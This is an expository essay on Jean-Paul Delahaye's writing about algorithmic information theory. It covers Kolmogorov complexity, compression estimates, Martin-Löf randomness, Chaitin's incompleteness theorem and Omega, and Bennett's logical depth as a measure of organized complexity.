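# Jean-Paul Delahaye's "Information, complexité et hasard" and "Complexités": Kolmogorov complexity, randomness and logical depth

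## The two books and Kolmogorov complexity

Jean-Paul Delahaye (born 1952) is a French computer scientist and mathematician who has explained algorithmic information theory to French readers since the early 1990s. The theory measures the complexity of an object, such as a text or a digital picture, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Mathematicians call this length the object's Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who defined it in 1965. Delahaye has written two books on information and complexity, *Information, complexité et hasard* ("Information, complexity and chance") and *Complexités*, as well as many articles and lectures on the subject.

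Delahaye has been a professor at Lille since 1988. In the preface to Delahaye's *Complexité aléatoire et complexité organisée* (2009), François Rodolphe recalls that Delahaye's 1982 thesis dealt with the logical limits of algorithms that work on real numbers. It was classified as numerical analysis because theoretical computer science was not yet considered a separate discipline. Delahaye then worked on artificial intelligence, mainly on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the consequences. He began research on Kolmogorov complexity in 1988. Since 1991 he has also written a monthly column in *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*.

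The Paris publisher Hermès published *Information, complexité et hasard* (1994) in its series "Langue, raisonnement, calcul" (language, reasoning, computation). Mario Borillo and Frédéric Nef directed the series, according to a lecture leaflet from INRA (2006), the French institute for agricultural research. The revised second edition (1999) was probably only lightly changed, since both editions have 275 pages and the bibliography fills the same sixteen pages in each. The series and the long bibliography suggest that the book was meant for academic readers. Benkirane (2023), in *Complexity – Annotated Bibliography*, calls it a brilliant review of theories of information and complexity, and mentions its detailed treatment of the limits of computation and of randomness in arithmetic.

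*Complexités* (2006), with the subtitle "aux limites des mathématiques et de l'informatique" (at the limits of mathematics and computer science), appeared on 13 October 2006. Its publisher was Pour la Science, which presumably had the magazine's general readership in view. Six days later Delahaye gave a lecture at INRA, which became the 2009 book and which he wrote up expressly for non-specialists. (A collective volume with almost the same title, ISTE's *Complexités 1* (2023), contains a chapter by Delahaye but is a different book.)

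### File size and entropy

The INRA lecture starts from two strings of 50 decimal digits. One consists of 50 zeros, and the other begins 26535897932384626433. Everyone agrees, Delahaye observes, that the second is more complex, and it is much harder to say by how much, or what one would be measuring. (The second string, as it happens, is the decimals of π from the sixth onwards.)

*Mesurer la complexité des objets numériques* (Delahaye, 2013) goes through candidate measures of complexity one by one, beginning with the simplest, the memory a file takes up before compression. At one byte per pixel, a picture of ten million pixels would be ten times as complex as a picture of one million. This doesn't match what anyone means by complexity, because an all-white picture would be exactly as complex as an equally large picture of a landscape or a microchip.

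His next candidate is Shannon entropy, from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. For a file s of n symbols it is

$$H(s) = -n\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the file that symbol i takes up. The result is a number of bits, and it has a practical meaning. Suppose a file uses the letter a half of the time, b a quarter of the time, and c and d an eighth of the time each. One can write a as 0, b as 10, c as 110 and d as 111, giving the short codes to the common letters. A file of 800 letters then takes 400 bits for the a's, 400 for the b's and 300 each for the c's and d's. That makes 1,400 bits, which is what the formula gives, and no other code that replaces letters one at a time does better.

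The all-white picture has zero entropy, as it should. But a million-pixel picture whose left half is white and right half is black has an entropy of a million bits, because each color fills half the pixels. A million black and white pixels scattered at random in equal numbers have the same entropy, and so does a portrait of that size with as much black as white. Delahaye calls this absurd. Entropy depends only on how often each symbol occurs, but the complexity of a picture also depends on where the symbols are.

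Counting pairs of neighbouring symbols, or squares of four pixels, improves the measure somewhat, but one can sort the squares into tidy blocks just as one can sort the pixels. Counting the different blocks of digits in a sequence also fails. Delahaye's counterexample is a sequence that David Champernowne introduced in 1933, the whole numbers written one after another: 0123456789101112 and so on. Every possible block of digits appears in it, and in the long run all blocks of the same length appear equally often. By any such count the sequence is as complex as possible, yet it follows a simple rule. The digits of π also pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, although a short formula generates them.

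Shannon designed entropy for sources that send messages with known probabilities, and a source that mostly sent half-white, half-black pictures would have low entropy. Delahaye's objection applies to entropy computed from the symbol counts of a single file, and it seems decisive against that use.

### Programs, universal machines and the definition

Delahaye sees one idea behind all these attempts, that an object is simple if it has a short description and complex if it has none. It is difficult to define what counts as a description. In ordinary language, or in an arbitrarily chosen formal language, the length of an object's shortest definition depends on the vocabulary, and one can shorten the definition of almost anything by inventing a word for it. Computability theory, which Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed between 1930 and 1936, provided a solution, which is to require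 that the description be a program.

Turing's model of a computer has a control mechanism and a tape, on which a movable head reads, writes and erases symbols. Each Turing machine follows one fixed program, and one can number the machines 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some are universal, which means that they take as input any machine's number i and some data d, and compute whatever machine i would compute from d. Common programming languages such as C, Java and Fortran are universal in the same sense, since a programmer can use any of them to write a program that runs programs written in the others.

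The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a finite string s of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s. Every text, picture or recording in a computer's memory is such a string. Delahaye calls the shortest program the minimal program and writes it s*. If several programs are equally short, he takes the first in alphabetical order. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at nearly the same definition at about the same time as Kolmogorov.

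K(s) still depends on the language, but only within limits, and the invariance theorem states them. If U and V are two universal machines, there is a constant $C_{U,V}$, the same for every string s, such that

$$|K_U(s) - K_V(s)| < C_{U,V}$$

For example, someone who has a short Java program for s can turn it into a C program for s by writing a Java interpreter in C and attaching the Java program to it. The C program is longer than the Java program by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every s. The same argument works from C to Java.

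A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it is far larger than a string of 40 bits. One could design a universal language in which a one-letter command prints a chosen 40-bit string, making that string about as simple as a string can be. The theorem allows this because the discrepancy between languages stays below a constant. So it is meaningless to say that one particular short string is more complex than another without specifying the machine. Delahaye worked on this problem with Fernando Soler-Toscano, Hector Zenil and Nicolas Gauvrit. They ran an enormous number of small Turing machines and counted a short string as simple if many of the machines produced it. This gives usable numbers for short strings, though they still depend on how the small machines are defined.

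### Four strings

Delahaye works through four examples in the 2013 article. Three are a billion bits long, and the other is a coin-toss string of any length.

The first string consists of a billion zeros. A program that counts from 1 to 1,000,000,000 and prints a 0 each time will produce it, and Delahaye puts K(s) below 200 bits. The Python program `print('0'*10**9)` produces the same string and is 16 characters long, or 128 bits, which is less than 0.00002% of the length of its output.

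The next string is the first billion binary digits of π, on which the statistical measures failed. Many known series converge to π, and a short program can sum one. Delahaye prints a 158-character C program that yields more than a thousand decimals, and a 200-character Haskell program by Jeremy Gibbons that produces digits until memory runs out. At eight bits a character, the Haskell program takes 1,600 bits. Delahaye's bound, K(s) < 2,000, leaves a little room for converting the digits to binary and stopping at the billionth. A shorter program may well exist, but it would only lower the bound.

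A string of n fair coin tosses, by contrast, almost always has a complexity close to n. K(s) is never much more than n, because a program can always produce a string of n bits by containing it whole, in the form "print 0110100...". It is also rarely much less, because a counting argument shows that fewer than one in $2^k$ strings of length n have a complexity below n − k.

Take n = 1,000 and k = 10, the figures that Delahaye (2003), in *La complexité mesurée*, uses. A string with a complexity below 990 has a program of at most 989 bits. There are at most 2 programs of length 1, 4 of length 2, 8 of length 3, and so on up to $2^{989}$ of length 989. Even with the empty program thrown in, they number at most

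$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{989} = 2^{990} - 1$$

Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than $2^{990}$ strings have a program shorter than 990 bits. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of length 1,000, so the share with a complexity below 990 is less than $2^{990}/2^{1000} = 1/2^{10}$, or one in 1,024. For k = 20, the same steps show that the share with a complexity below 980 is less than one in 1,048,576. Using n and k in place of the numbers proves the general claim.

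The result does not depend on the length n. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. If someone tosses a coin a billion times, the chance that any program could shorten the outcome by more than 100 bits is less than one in $10^{30}$. Coin tosses thus almost always produce strings of nearly maximal Kolmogorov complexity, although these strings have no organization, which is why Delahaye wants a second measure alongside this one.

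His last example mixes chance with order. He takes 500 million random bits and writes each one twice, so that 011 becomes 001111. The new string has a billion bits, but its complexity is only about 500 million. It cannot be much higher, because a program can contain the original 500 million bits and an instruction to double each one. If a program much shorter than 500 million bits could print the doubled string, a small change would make it print only every second bit, which gives the original string. But a random string almost certainly has no program that short.

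Entropy computed from single bits would not reflect the doubling and would come to the full billion bits. Entropy computed from successive pairs would come to the correct 500 million bits, because there are 500 million pairs and only 00 and 11 occur, about equally often. But whoever computes it has to think of using pairs in advance. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on anyone spotting the regularity first, because its definition covers all programs, including those that exploit regularities nobody has thought of yet.

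### Compression as an estimate

Because the definition is so general, no algorithm computes K(s) for every string. In practice people estimate it with lossless compression, which allows the original file to be restored exactly. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is a program for the original. If a ten-megabyte file compresses to three, its Kolmogorov complexity is at most three megabytes plus the length of the unpacking program, which is again a constant. Compression that discards detail, as in most photo and film formats, gives no such bound because the original cannot be restored exactly.

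In *La complexité mesurée* Delahaye illustrates the idea with two paintings by Piet Mondrian, a windmill of 1908 and one of the spare later works that made Mondrian famous. When both images are compressed, the later one takes a sixth as many bits as the windmill, and Delahaye concludes that Mondrian's paintings became less complex over time. The comparison works as an illustration, but two pictures are weak evidence for a trend, and a scan also records brushwork and canvas.

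Compression gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and sometimes a very poor one. Ordinary compression programs look for repeated passages and uneven frequencies. The binary digits of π have too little of either to help, so a billion of them still take up roughly a billion bits after compression, although their true complexity is below 2,000 bits.

The estimates have nevertheless proved useful for comparing files. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, name classification as one of the two main applications of the theory, along with the definition of randomness. The underlying notion is relative complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to draw on. If x and y have a great deal in common, this program is short. To estimate it, one joins the two files end to end and compresses the result. Rudi Cilibrasi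 and Paul Vitányi, whose 2005 paper Delahaye cites for the classification of texts, turn this into a distance. With C for compressed size, it is

$$d(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x),\,C(y))}{\max(C(x),\,C(y))}$$

Suppose that two books compress to 300 kilobytes each. If the joined file compresses to 590 kilobytes, the first book barely helps to compress the second, and the distance is 290/300, or 0.97. If it compresses to 450, the distance is 0.5, and the books probably share a language, and perhaps an author or a subject. Once the distance has been computed for every pair in a collection, a standard clustering method can arrange the files in a tree, with similar files on neighbouring branches. Researchers have used such methods, which require no knowledge of grammar, harmony or genes, to group languages and pieces of music, filter spam, and reconstruct the family trees of species from their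 genetic sequences.

Delahaye probably claims too much when he takes these applications as proof that a universal measure is winning out over narrow, purpose-built ones. A compression program exploits only the regularities its designers provided for, and biologists who compare genomes this way often use compressors built for DNA, because general ones shorten it very little. Some of the purpose-built knowledge is therefore now in the compressor. The definition of K(s) does give a reason to expect that a better compressor will give a better comparison, whatever the files contain.

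## Randomness and Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

A fair coin is as likely to give 40 zeros in a row as 1101100010111011101000011111101110100100, a pair Delahaye uses in *La complexité mesurée*. Each string has a probability of one in $2^{40}$, about one in a trillion, yet only the zeros would make us suspect the coin. The encyclopedia essay *Randomness* quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace's explanation that we sort the possible outcomes into classes, and an outcome seems extraordinary when its class has very few members.

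Kolmogorov complexity defines Laplace's classes precisely. Suppose 1,000 tosses all come up zero. Every particular string of 1,000 tosses is improbable, so the improbability of this one is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. But the string also belongs to the class of strings with a complexity below 900, which one could have specified before the first toss. By the counting argument, a fair coin has a probability of less than $2^{-100}$ of producing a string in that class.

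This suggests a definition of randomness for finite strings. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, call a string random if its complexity is roughly equal to its length, that is, if it is incompressible. The definition has to be approximate because K(s) depends slightly on the machine, and a cutoff between strings that can be shortened by nine bits and those that can be shortened by ten would be arbitrary.

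Kolmogorov proposed this as an adequate formalization of the intuitive notion. In 1966, the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf thought it needed to be justified by a proof that incompressible strings have the properties that probability theory leads us to expect of coin tosses. One such property is a rough balance of zeros and ones. If a string of a million bits has 700,000 ones, a program can list all the strings of that kind in order and pick out the right one by its position. There are fewer than $2^{882{,}000}$ of them, so the position takes at most 882,000 bits. That saves 118,000 bits, far more than the length of the listing routine, so an incompressible string can't be this unbalanced. The same argument works for any other regularity that confines a string to a small class that a program can list.

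### Martin-Löf's tests

Randomness can be defined precisely for infinite sequences, though it took mathematicians several attempts. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of zeros and ones is random if ones make up half of it in the long run, and still make up half of any subsequence that a gambler might select by a rule. One can't allow every subsequence, because an infinite sequence always contains infinitely many zeros or infinitely many ones, and so has a constant subsequence. Restricting the gambler to computable rules avoids this problem. But Jean Ville showed in 1939 that some sequences pass this test for every computable rule even though the share of ones never drops below half, which would not happen with coin tosses.

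Martin-Löf's solution was to require that the sequence pass every statistical test that an algorithm can carry out. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a test is an algorithm that lists finite strings, and $U_k$ is the set of sequences that begin with one of them. The probability that a sequence of coin tosses falls in $U_k$ must be at most $1/2^k$. A sequence fails the test if it lies in all the sets $U_k$, and it is random if it fails no test. For example, if $U_k$ is the set of sequences whose first k odd-numbered bits are all 0, a sequence fails the test when all its odd-numbered bits are 0.

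The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests, but they fail one of Martin-Löf's. Let $U_k$ contain the sequences that begin with the first k binary digits of π. The probability of $U_k$ is $1/2^k$, a program can compute the digits and so list the sets, and the digit sequence of π lies in all of them. The same construction gives a test that Champernowne's sequence fails, and one for any other sequence that a program generates. The definition excludes these sequences because a rule generates them, even if nobody would notice the rule. Their digits may still work well in a simulation.

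Without the restriction to algorithms, no sequence would be random, since every sequence x fails the test "begins like x". Terwijn concludes that there can be no absolute notion of randomness, and that one must always specify with respect to what a sequence is random. With the restriction, almost every sequence is random. We can number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and combine them into a universal test whose $U_k$ is the union of $U_{k+1}$ from test 1, $U_{k+2}$ from test 2, and so on. The probability of this union is at most $1/2^{k+1} + 1/2^{k+2} + \dots = 1/2^k$. A sequence that fails any test also fails the universal one, and the probability that a sequence of coin tosses does so is zero, since it is at most $1/2^k$ for every k.

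Martin-Löf's definition turns out to be equivalent to incompressibility. According to the theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye state, an infinite sequence s is random exactly when there is a limit, c bits, to how much a program can shorten any of its beginnings. If $s_{1:n}$ denotes the first n bits of s, this means that every n satisfies

$$K(s_{1:n}) \ge n - c$$

The theorem needs a small change in the definition of K, because under the definition used so far, no sequence would qualify. Take the first m bits of any sequence, put a 1 in front, and read the result as a binary number N. A program that contains only the next N bits can count them to get N, then recover the first m bits from N. The program is therefore about m bits shorter than the string it produces, and m can be as large as one likes. The remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, in which the machine can tell from the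 program itself where it ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. This raises the complexity of a string by an amount that grows only like the logarithm of its length.

To prove one direction, let $U_k$ contain the sequences with some beginning that a program can shorten by more than $k$ bits. An algorithm can list these beginnings by running all programs in parallel. If a program of length $\ell$ produces such a beginning, the beginning is more than $\ell + k$ bits long, so its probability is below $2^{-k} \cdot 2^{-\ell}$. For self-delimiting programs, the sum of all the $2^{-\ell}$ is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so $U_k$ has a probability of at most $2^{-k}$. A sequence that can be compressed without limit lies in every $U_k$ and therefore fails a test. In the other direction, a sequence that fails a test lies in sets of arbitrarily small probability, and one can give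 the members of a small set short descriptions.

### Delahaye's thesis and its rivals

Delahaye has argued since 1993 that this definition captures the intuitive notion of a random sequence, just as the Turing machine captures the intuitive notion of computation according to the Church–Turing thesis. Under that thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever any reasonable mechanical method can. Nobody can prove this, because "reasonable mechanical method" is an informal notion, but people believe it largely because the definitions that Turing, Church and others devised independently all pick out the same functions. Delahaye named the corresponding claim about randomness in *The Martin-Löf Thesis* (2011). That claim has similar support, since passing all tests and being incompressible seem like quite different properties but pick out the same sequences.

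But mathematicians agree less about the definition of randomness than about that of computation. In 1971 Claus-Peter Schnorr objected that Martin-Löf's tests are not fully constructive, because they give only an upper bound on the probability of each $U_k$. He required that the exact probability be computable. This leaves fewer tests, so more sequences count as random. In *Mathematical metaphysics of randomness*, Muchnik, Semenov and Uspensky (1998) introduced a definition in which a sequence is random if no computable strategy can win a betting game against it. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is unpredictable in this sense, and whether the converse holds was long one of the main open problems in the field. Other, stricter definitions allow tests that no algorithm can carry out.

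The philosopher Christopher Porter, in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), rejects all the published theses of this kind. He thinks a definition of randomness should be judged by whether it captures a notion of typicality found in classical mathematics, in theorems that hold "almost everywhere", rather than by whether it captures an intuition. One such theorem says that a function of bounded variation (one whose total rise and fall is finite) has a derivative at almost every point. The points at which all computable functions of bounded variation have a derivative are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. For computable functions that only increase, a weaker kind of randomness is enough. A theorem of Henri Lebesgue on averages leads to Schnorr's definition.

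These results count against Delahaye's comparison with the Church–Turing thesis, because different theorems single out different definitions. Martin-Löf's definition does have a practical advantage over Schnorr's, which allows no universal test. Little of what Delahaye does with randomness depends on which definition he uses, because they all exclude π and accept almost every sequence of coin tosses.

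### Chaitin's theorem

It is easy to obtain an incompressible string by tossing a coin, but harder to prove that a long string is incompressible. Chaitin (1974) measured the difficulty of proving theorems by the number of bits in the axioms, and found a limit that applies to every consistent formal theory able to handle elementary arithmetic. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check proofs. Examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics.

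For any chosen number L, say 20,000, we can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the theory, shortest first. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "K(s) > 20,000", where s is a specific string, and prints s.

Suppose that the axioms, the rules and the search routine take up 10,000 bits. The number 20,000 takes 15 more in binary, so the whole program is 10,015 bits long. If the program finds a proof that K(s) > 20,000 for some string s, it prints s. K(s) is then at most 10,015, so the theory has proved something false. A consistent theory can't prove this particular falsehood, because it could also follow the program step by step until it prints s, and so prove that K(s) is not above 20,000. The search therefore never succeeds, and the theory can't prove "K(s) > 20,000" for any string s.

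For illustration, if the search routine took 50 million bits, one could set L to 100 million, which takes 27 bits to write down. A suitable L always exists because a number grows much faster than the space needed to write it.

Nearly all of these unprovable statements are true. By the counting argument, anyone who tosses a coin 20,100 times will almost certainly get a string with a complexity above 20,000, but the theory can't prove it.

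The argument adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell attributed to the librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the first number that cannot be named in under a billion words" names that number in far fewer than a billion words. Chaitin turned the paradox into a theorem by replacing naming with proving. In the 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin recalled telephoning Gödel in 1974 to describe the new proof. Gödel replied that it didn't matter which paradox one used.

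Simplicity is much easier to prove than complexity, because a short program that outputs s is a proof that K(s) is small. Delahaye concludes in *La complexité mesurée* that a theory determines K(s) for only a few strings, and for none beyond a certain length. He attributes this to the hidden structure that random-looking objects can have. The digits of π have such structure, and no general method can rule it out for a given string.

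K is therefore not computable. If an algorithm could calculate K(s) for every s, a short program could go through all strings in order, calculate the complexity of each, and print the first one above 20,000, which is the same contradiction as before. One can, however, approach K(s) from above by running all programs shorter than s in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed s so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(s), but one can't know when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and may yet print s.

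### The halting probability Ω

The difficulty is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Chaitin packed all the answers into a single number:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over all self-delimiting programs p that halt, and |p| is the length of p in bits. If the only such programs were 0 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. One can think of Ω as the probability that a machine halts when coin tosses supply its program bit by bit. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects that Ω is not the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, under any probability distribution over the programs. This objection doesn't seem to apply to the coin-toss description, because that description assigns probabilities to infinite sequences of tosses, some of which never complete a program.

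Someone who knew the first n bits of Ω could decide the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. They would run all programs side by side and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever a program p halted, until the total reached the number given by those n bits. Any program of at most n bits still running at that point would never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

It follows that Ω is random. With its first n bits, one can find every string that has a program of n bits or fewer, and then print a string that has no such program. That string's complexity is above n, so the complexity of the n bits can't be much below n. The digits of Ω are therefore Martin-Löf random even though Ω is precisely defined, which not everyone would expect of a random sequence. Some stricter definitions of randomness exclude Ω.

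In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen prove in a few lines that a theory can determine only finitely many bits of Ω. If a theory could determine infinitely many bits, even widely scattered ones, a program could find them by searching through proofs. A description of Ω could then leave out each of these bits, so one could compress Ω without limit. Chaitin programmed a universal machine in Lisp and calculated that, for this machine, the number of bits a theory can determine exceeds the theory's complexity by at most 15,328.

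Chaitin also constructed an equation in whole numbers, with a parameter n, that has infinitely many solutions if the nth bit of Ω is 1 and finitely many if it is 0. Delahaye wrote about this equation in 1989 in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society. Chaitin concluded that number theory is "infected with uncertainty and randomness". In a paper on this result, Raatikainen questions whether it supports such a strong conclusion. The equation encodes the halting problem by design, so it proves that arithmetic contains such questions, but it is little evidence of how common they are among the questions that number theorists ask.

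### Can theorems be more complex than axioms?

According to a popular reading of Chaitin's theorem, a theory can't prove anything more complex than its own axioms. Chaitin himself argued for this reading in *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), where he compared deriving a theorem that contains more information than the axioms to getting a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. The proof gives this reading some support, because the search program has to contain the axioms. If a theory has a complexity of N bits, it can't prove that any string has a complexity above N + c, where c depends on the programming language but not on the theory.

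But this reading is false if taken literally. Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n. When n has a million random digits, this theorem has a complexity of more than three million bits, while the theory's axioms fit on a page. Calude and Jürgensen, who give this example, note that Chaitin had already discussed it in 1992. Chaitin also had a more careful version of the reading, that one can't prove a theorem more complex than the axioms and know that one has done so. This version is much closer to his incompleteness theorem.

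In 1989, Michiel van Lambalgen criticized a weaker form of the popular reading, that the limit on provable complexity measures how strong a theory is. He argued that infinitely many theories of different strength, between Peano arithmetic and set theory, share the same limit, and that nobody knew whether the limit for set theory was higher than the one for Peano arithmetic.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, identified what determines the limit. He measures complexity by a program's position in a numbered list instead of its length in bits. The limit is set by the first program in the list that never halts but that the theory can't prove never halts. For any string s, the theory can't rule out that this program will eventually halt and print s, so it can't prove that any string has a complexity above the program's position. That position depends on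 how the programs are numbered. Raatikainen constructs one numbering in which the limit is zero for ZFC and every weaker sound theory, and another in which a theory whose axioms have a complexity of 1 proves that a string has an enormous complexity.

He admits that these numberings are bizarre, and his other examples are more convincing. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak theory of the whole numbers, while second-order arithmetic is strong enough for all of ordinary mathematics. If second-order arithmetic has the higher limit, one can raise the limit of Robinson arithmetic to the same level by adding a finite list of true statements that particular programs never halt. One more such statement raises it further. Yet the enlarged theory can still prove hardly any mathematics. The complexity of a theory's axioms is no better as a measure of its strength. A list of equations of the form n = n,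 for arbitrarily chosen numbers, can be as complex as one likes, but it is weaker than the single axiom that everything equals itself.

Raatikainen's examples refute the idea that the limit measures strength. They don't affect the bound of N + c, which is all Chaitin's proof gives. Raatikainen suspects that people assumed that a limit sufficient for the proof was the lowest possible one.

Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the popular reading by using a different measure, the complexity of a sentence minus its length. This handles n + 1 = 1 + n, because the sentence gets longer as n becomes more complex. They prove that every theory has a bound on this measure that none of its theorems exceeds, but they concede that the bound doesn't measure the theory's power.

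The rescue achieves less than it seems to. Grenet (2009), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrected a mistake in their definition and supplied a step missing from their proof. A formula can serve as its own description if one adds an end marker, such as ++, so its complexity exceeds its length by at most a constant. Grenet notes that this bound holds for every well-formed formula. That includes 0 = 1, so the bound can't separate provable formulas from unprovable ones.

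Calude and Jürgensen also conclude that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence is true does not. However, they count sentences as a share of all strings of symbols, and by the same reasoning the share of strings that are well-formed also tends to zero. Salehi wants to save as much of Chaitin's principle as logic allows, but judges that nobody has yet found a satisfactory measure.

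Delahaye's position may have shifted. Raatikainen lists his 1989 article among the works that repeat Chaitin's interpretation. Calude and Jürgensen cite *Information, complexité et hasard* among the books that discuss Chaitin's approach to incompleteness, but they don't indicate which reading it favours. In *La complexité mesurée*, from 2003, Delahaye says only that a theory can determine few values of K. This version makes no claim about the complexity of the theory's axioms, and none of the objections applies to it.

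## Logical depth as a measure of organized complexity

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for sequences of coin tosses, which have no organization. Yet in *La complexité mesurée* (2003), Delahaye still equated low Kolmogorov complexity with being regular and strongly structured. By that measure, a string of a million zeros would be about as structured as anything can be, and a living cell would be less structured than a crystal because it takes far more bits to describe.

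Delahaye dropped this equation in his 2006 INRA lecture, where he observed that "complex" can mean either disordered and random or organized, with many varied parts that fit together. He called these random complexity and organized complexity, and K(s) measures only the first. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (Okamoto, 2019) recounts that the American scientist Warren Weaver had drawn a similar distinction in the 1940s. Mechanics can predict the motion of a few billiard balls and statistics can handle millions of them, but neither helps much with a living thing, whose cells depend on one another.

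In *Mesurer la complexité des objets numériques*, Delahaye replaces the line from order to disorder with three poles: the random, the perfectly simple and the highly organized. His chapter "Deux complexités" in the 2023 ISTE volume opens with the same three poles. The rest of its headings follow a column he wrote in 2013, so his view had probably changed little in ten years.

### Running time instead of length

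Delahaye prefers to measure organized complexity by logical depth, which the American physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1977 and made precise in 1988. In its simplest form, the logical depth P(s) of a string s is the number of steps its minimal program s* takes to output it.

Random strings and very regular strings are both shallow. The minimal program for a coin-toss string s is more or less "print s", which only copies out s. A program that prints 01 a million times is much shorter but also runs quickly. By contrast, Delahaye's column in Pour la Science (2013) gives the Mandelbrot set as an example of depth. A point c of the plane belongs to this set if the sequence that starts at 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c stays bounded. A few lines of code define the set, but drawing it in detail takes a long calculation.

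The running time of the fastest program for s would measure little more than the length of s, because every string of n bits has a "print s" program that takes about n steps, and no program can write n bits in fewer than n steps.

P(s) has its own weakness, because the minimal program may be only a few bits shorter than a much faster one. Bennett described this problem in 1988, in a passage quoted in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023). Suppose that the shortest program for calculating binary digits of π takes 1,600 bits, and that a print program takes 50 bits more than the string it prints. For the first 1,500 digits, the print program is minimal, at 1,550 bits, and P(s) is about 1,500 steps. For the first 1,600 digits, the print program needs 1,650 bits, so the calculating program is minimal and P(s) jumps to the calculation's running time. Changing the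 programming language can cause a similar jump.

Bennett's first remedy was to admit programs up to b bits longer than the minimal one. If T(p) is the running time of program p, the depth becomes

$$P_b(s) = \min\{\,T(p) : p \text{ outputs } s \text{ and } |p| \le K(s) + b\,\}$$

This depth can still drop sharply when b rises by a single bit and admits a faster program, so one has to look at the whole range of b. If the same two programs are the only candidates for the first 10,000 digits of π, the print program is now 8,450 bits longer than the calculating one. The depth is the time the calculation takes for every b below 8,450, and about 10,000 steps from 8,450 on. The b at which the drop occurs indicates how strong the evidence is that someone or something calculated the digits.

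Bennett's later definition, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), makes this idea explicit. A string is d-deep with b bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least b bits. Bennett thinks of a program as an explanation of its output, and of each superfluous bit as an ad hoc assumption. Another version of the definition considers all the programs that output the string and gives more weight to shorter ones.

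A construction in the survey by Semenov and colleagues shows that some strings are enormously deep. It uses strings of a million bits and a time limit of $10^{100}$ steps. By the counting argument, at least one of these strings has no shorter program that produces it within the limit. The construction selects the first such string in alphabetical order. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits can find this string by running every program shorter than a million bits for $10^{100}$ steps. The string therefore has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, but any program that produces it within the time limit is at least a million bits long.

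### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of organization that can't rise quickly, except by a very unlikely accident. In his example, a flask of sterile nutrient solution doesn't turn into a bacterial culture by itself, although the second law of thermodynamics would allow it. If someone adds a single bacterium, the flask soon fills with bacteria. Bennett thinks nearly all the increase in organization comes with that one bacterium, since the later ones are mostly copies.

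According to the slow growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The deterministic case has a short proof. Suppose that a short, fast program q turns x into y, and that y is deep with b bits of significance. Any fast program p for x, followed by q, is a fast program for y, so the combination must be compressible by at least b bits. At most |q| of those bits can come from q, so p must be compressible by about b − |q| bits. Since this holds for every fast program for x, x was already deep, with slightly less significance.

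The proof fails for P(s) because the combination of p and q might be just one bit longer than the minimal program of y, and P(s) would then exclude it, however fast it was. Delahaye acknowledges that only the refined versions satisfy the law, but he finds them harder to apply, so he uses the simple P(s) for practical estimates.

Depth can also decline. Bennett describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change color step by step according to a fixed rule. Starting from a simple pattern, its state gets steadily deeper, but after an extremely long run it is shallow again because almost no evidence of its history is left.

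### Digits on a tree trunk

Delahaye argues for logical depth with a thought experiment in Pour la Science. Someone finds a billion binary digits of π marked on a tree trunk, with long strokes for ones and short strokes for zeros. Weather or insects may have made the marks by chance, or some process, physical or human, may have calculated the digits and then copied them onto the tree. Delahaye compares the chance explanation to the belief, before Pasteur, that rats could arise from a heap of damp rags. The rats in the rags, like all others, are the product of more than three billion years of evolution, which he regards as a kind of computation.

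The low Kolmogorov complexity of the digits rules out chance, as it did for the 1,000 zeros from a coin. A billion long strokes in a row would rule out chance just as firmly, even though that pattern is shallow. Depth matters only for the further claim that the process that produced the digits involved a long calculation.

### Four classes of object

Delahaye's two measures together give four classes of object:

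| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Low K(s)** | strings of zeros, crystals | digits of π, the Thue–Morse sequence |
| **High K(s)** | typical coin-toss strings | microprocessors, living cells, cities, ecosystems |

He labels the bottom row "random", but the deep objects in that row can't be incompressible, because incompressible strings are shallow. Their complexity must be high but still well below their length.

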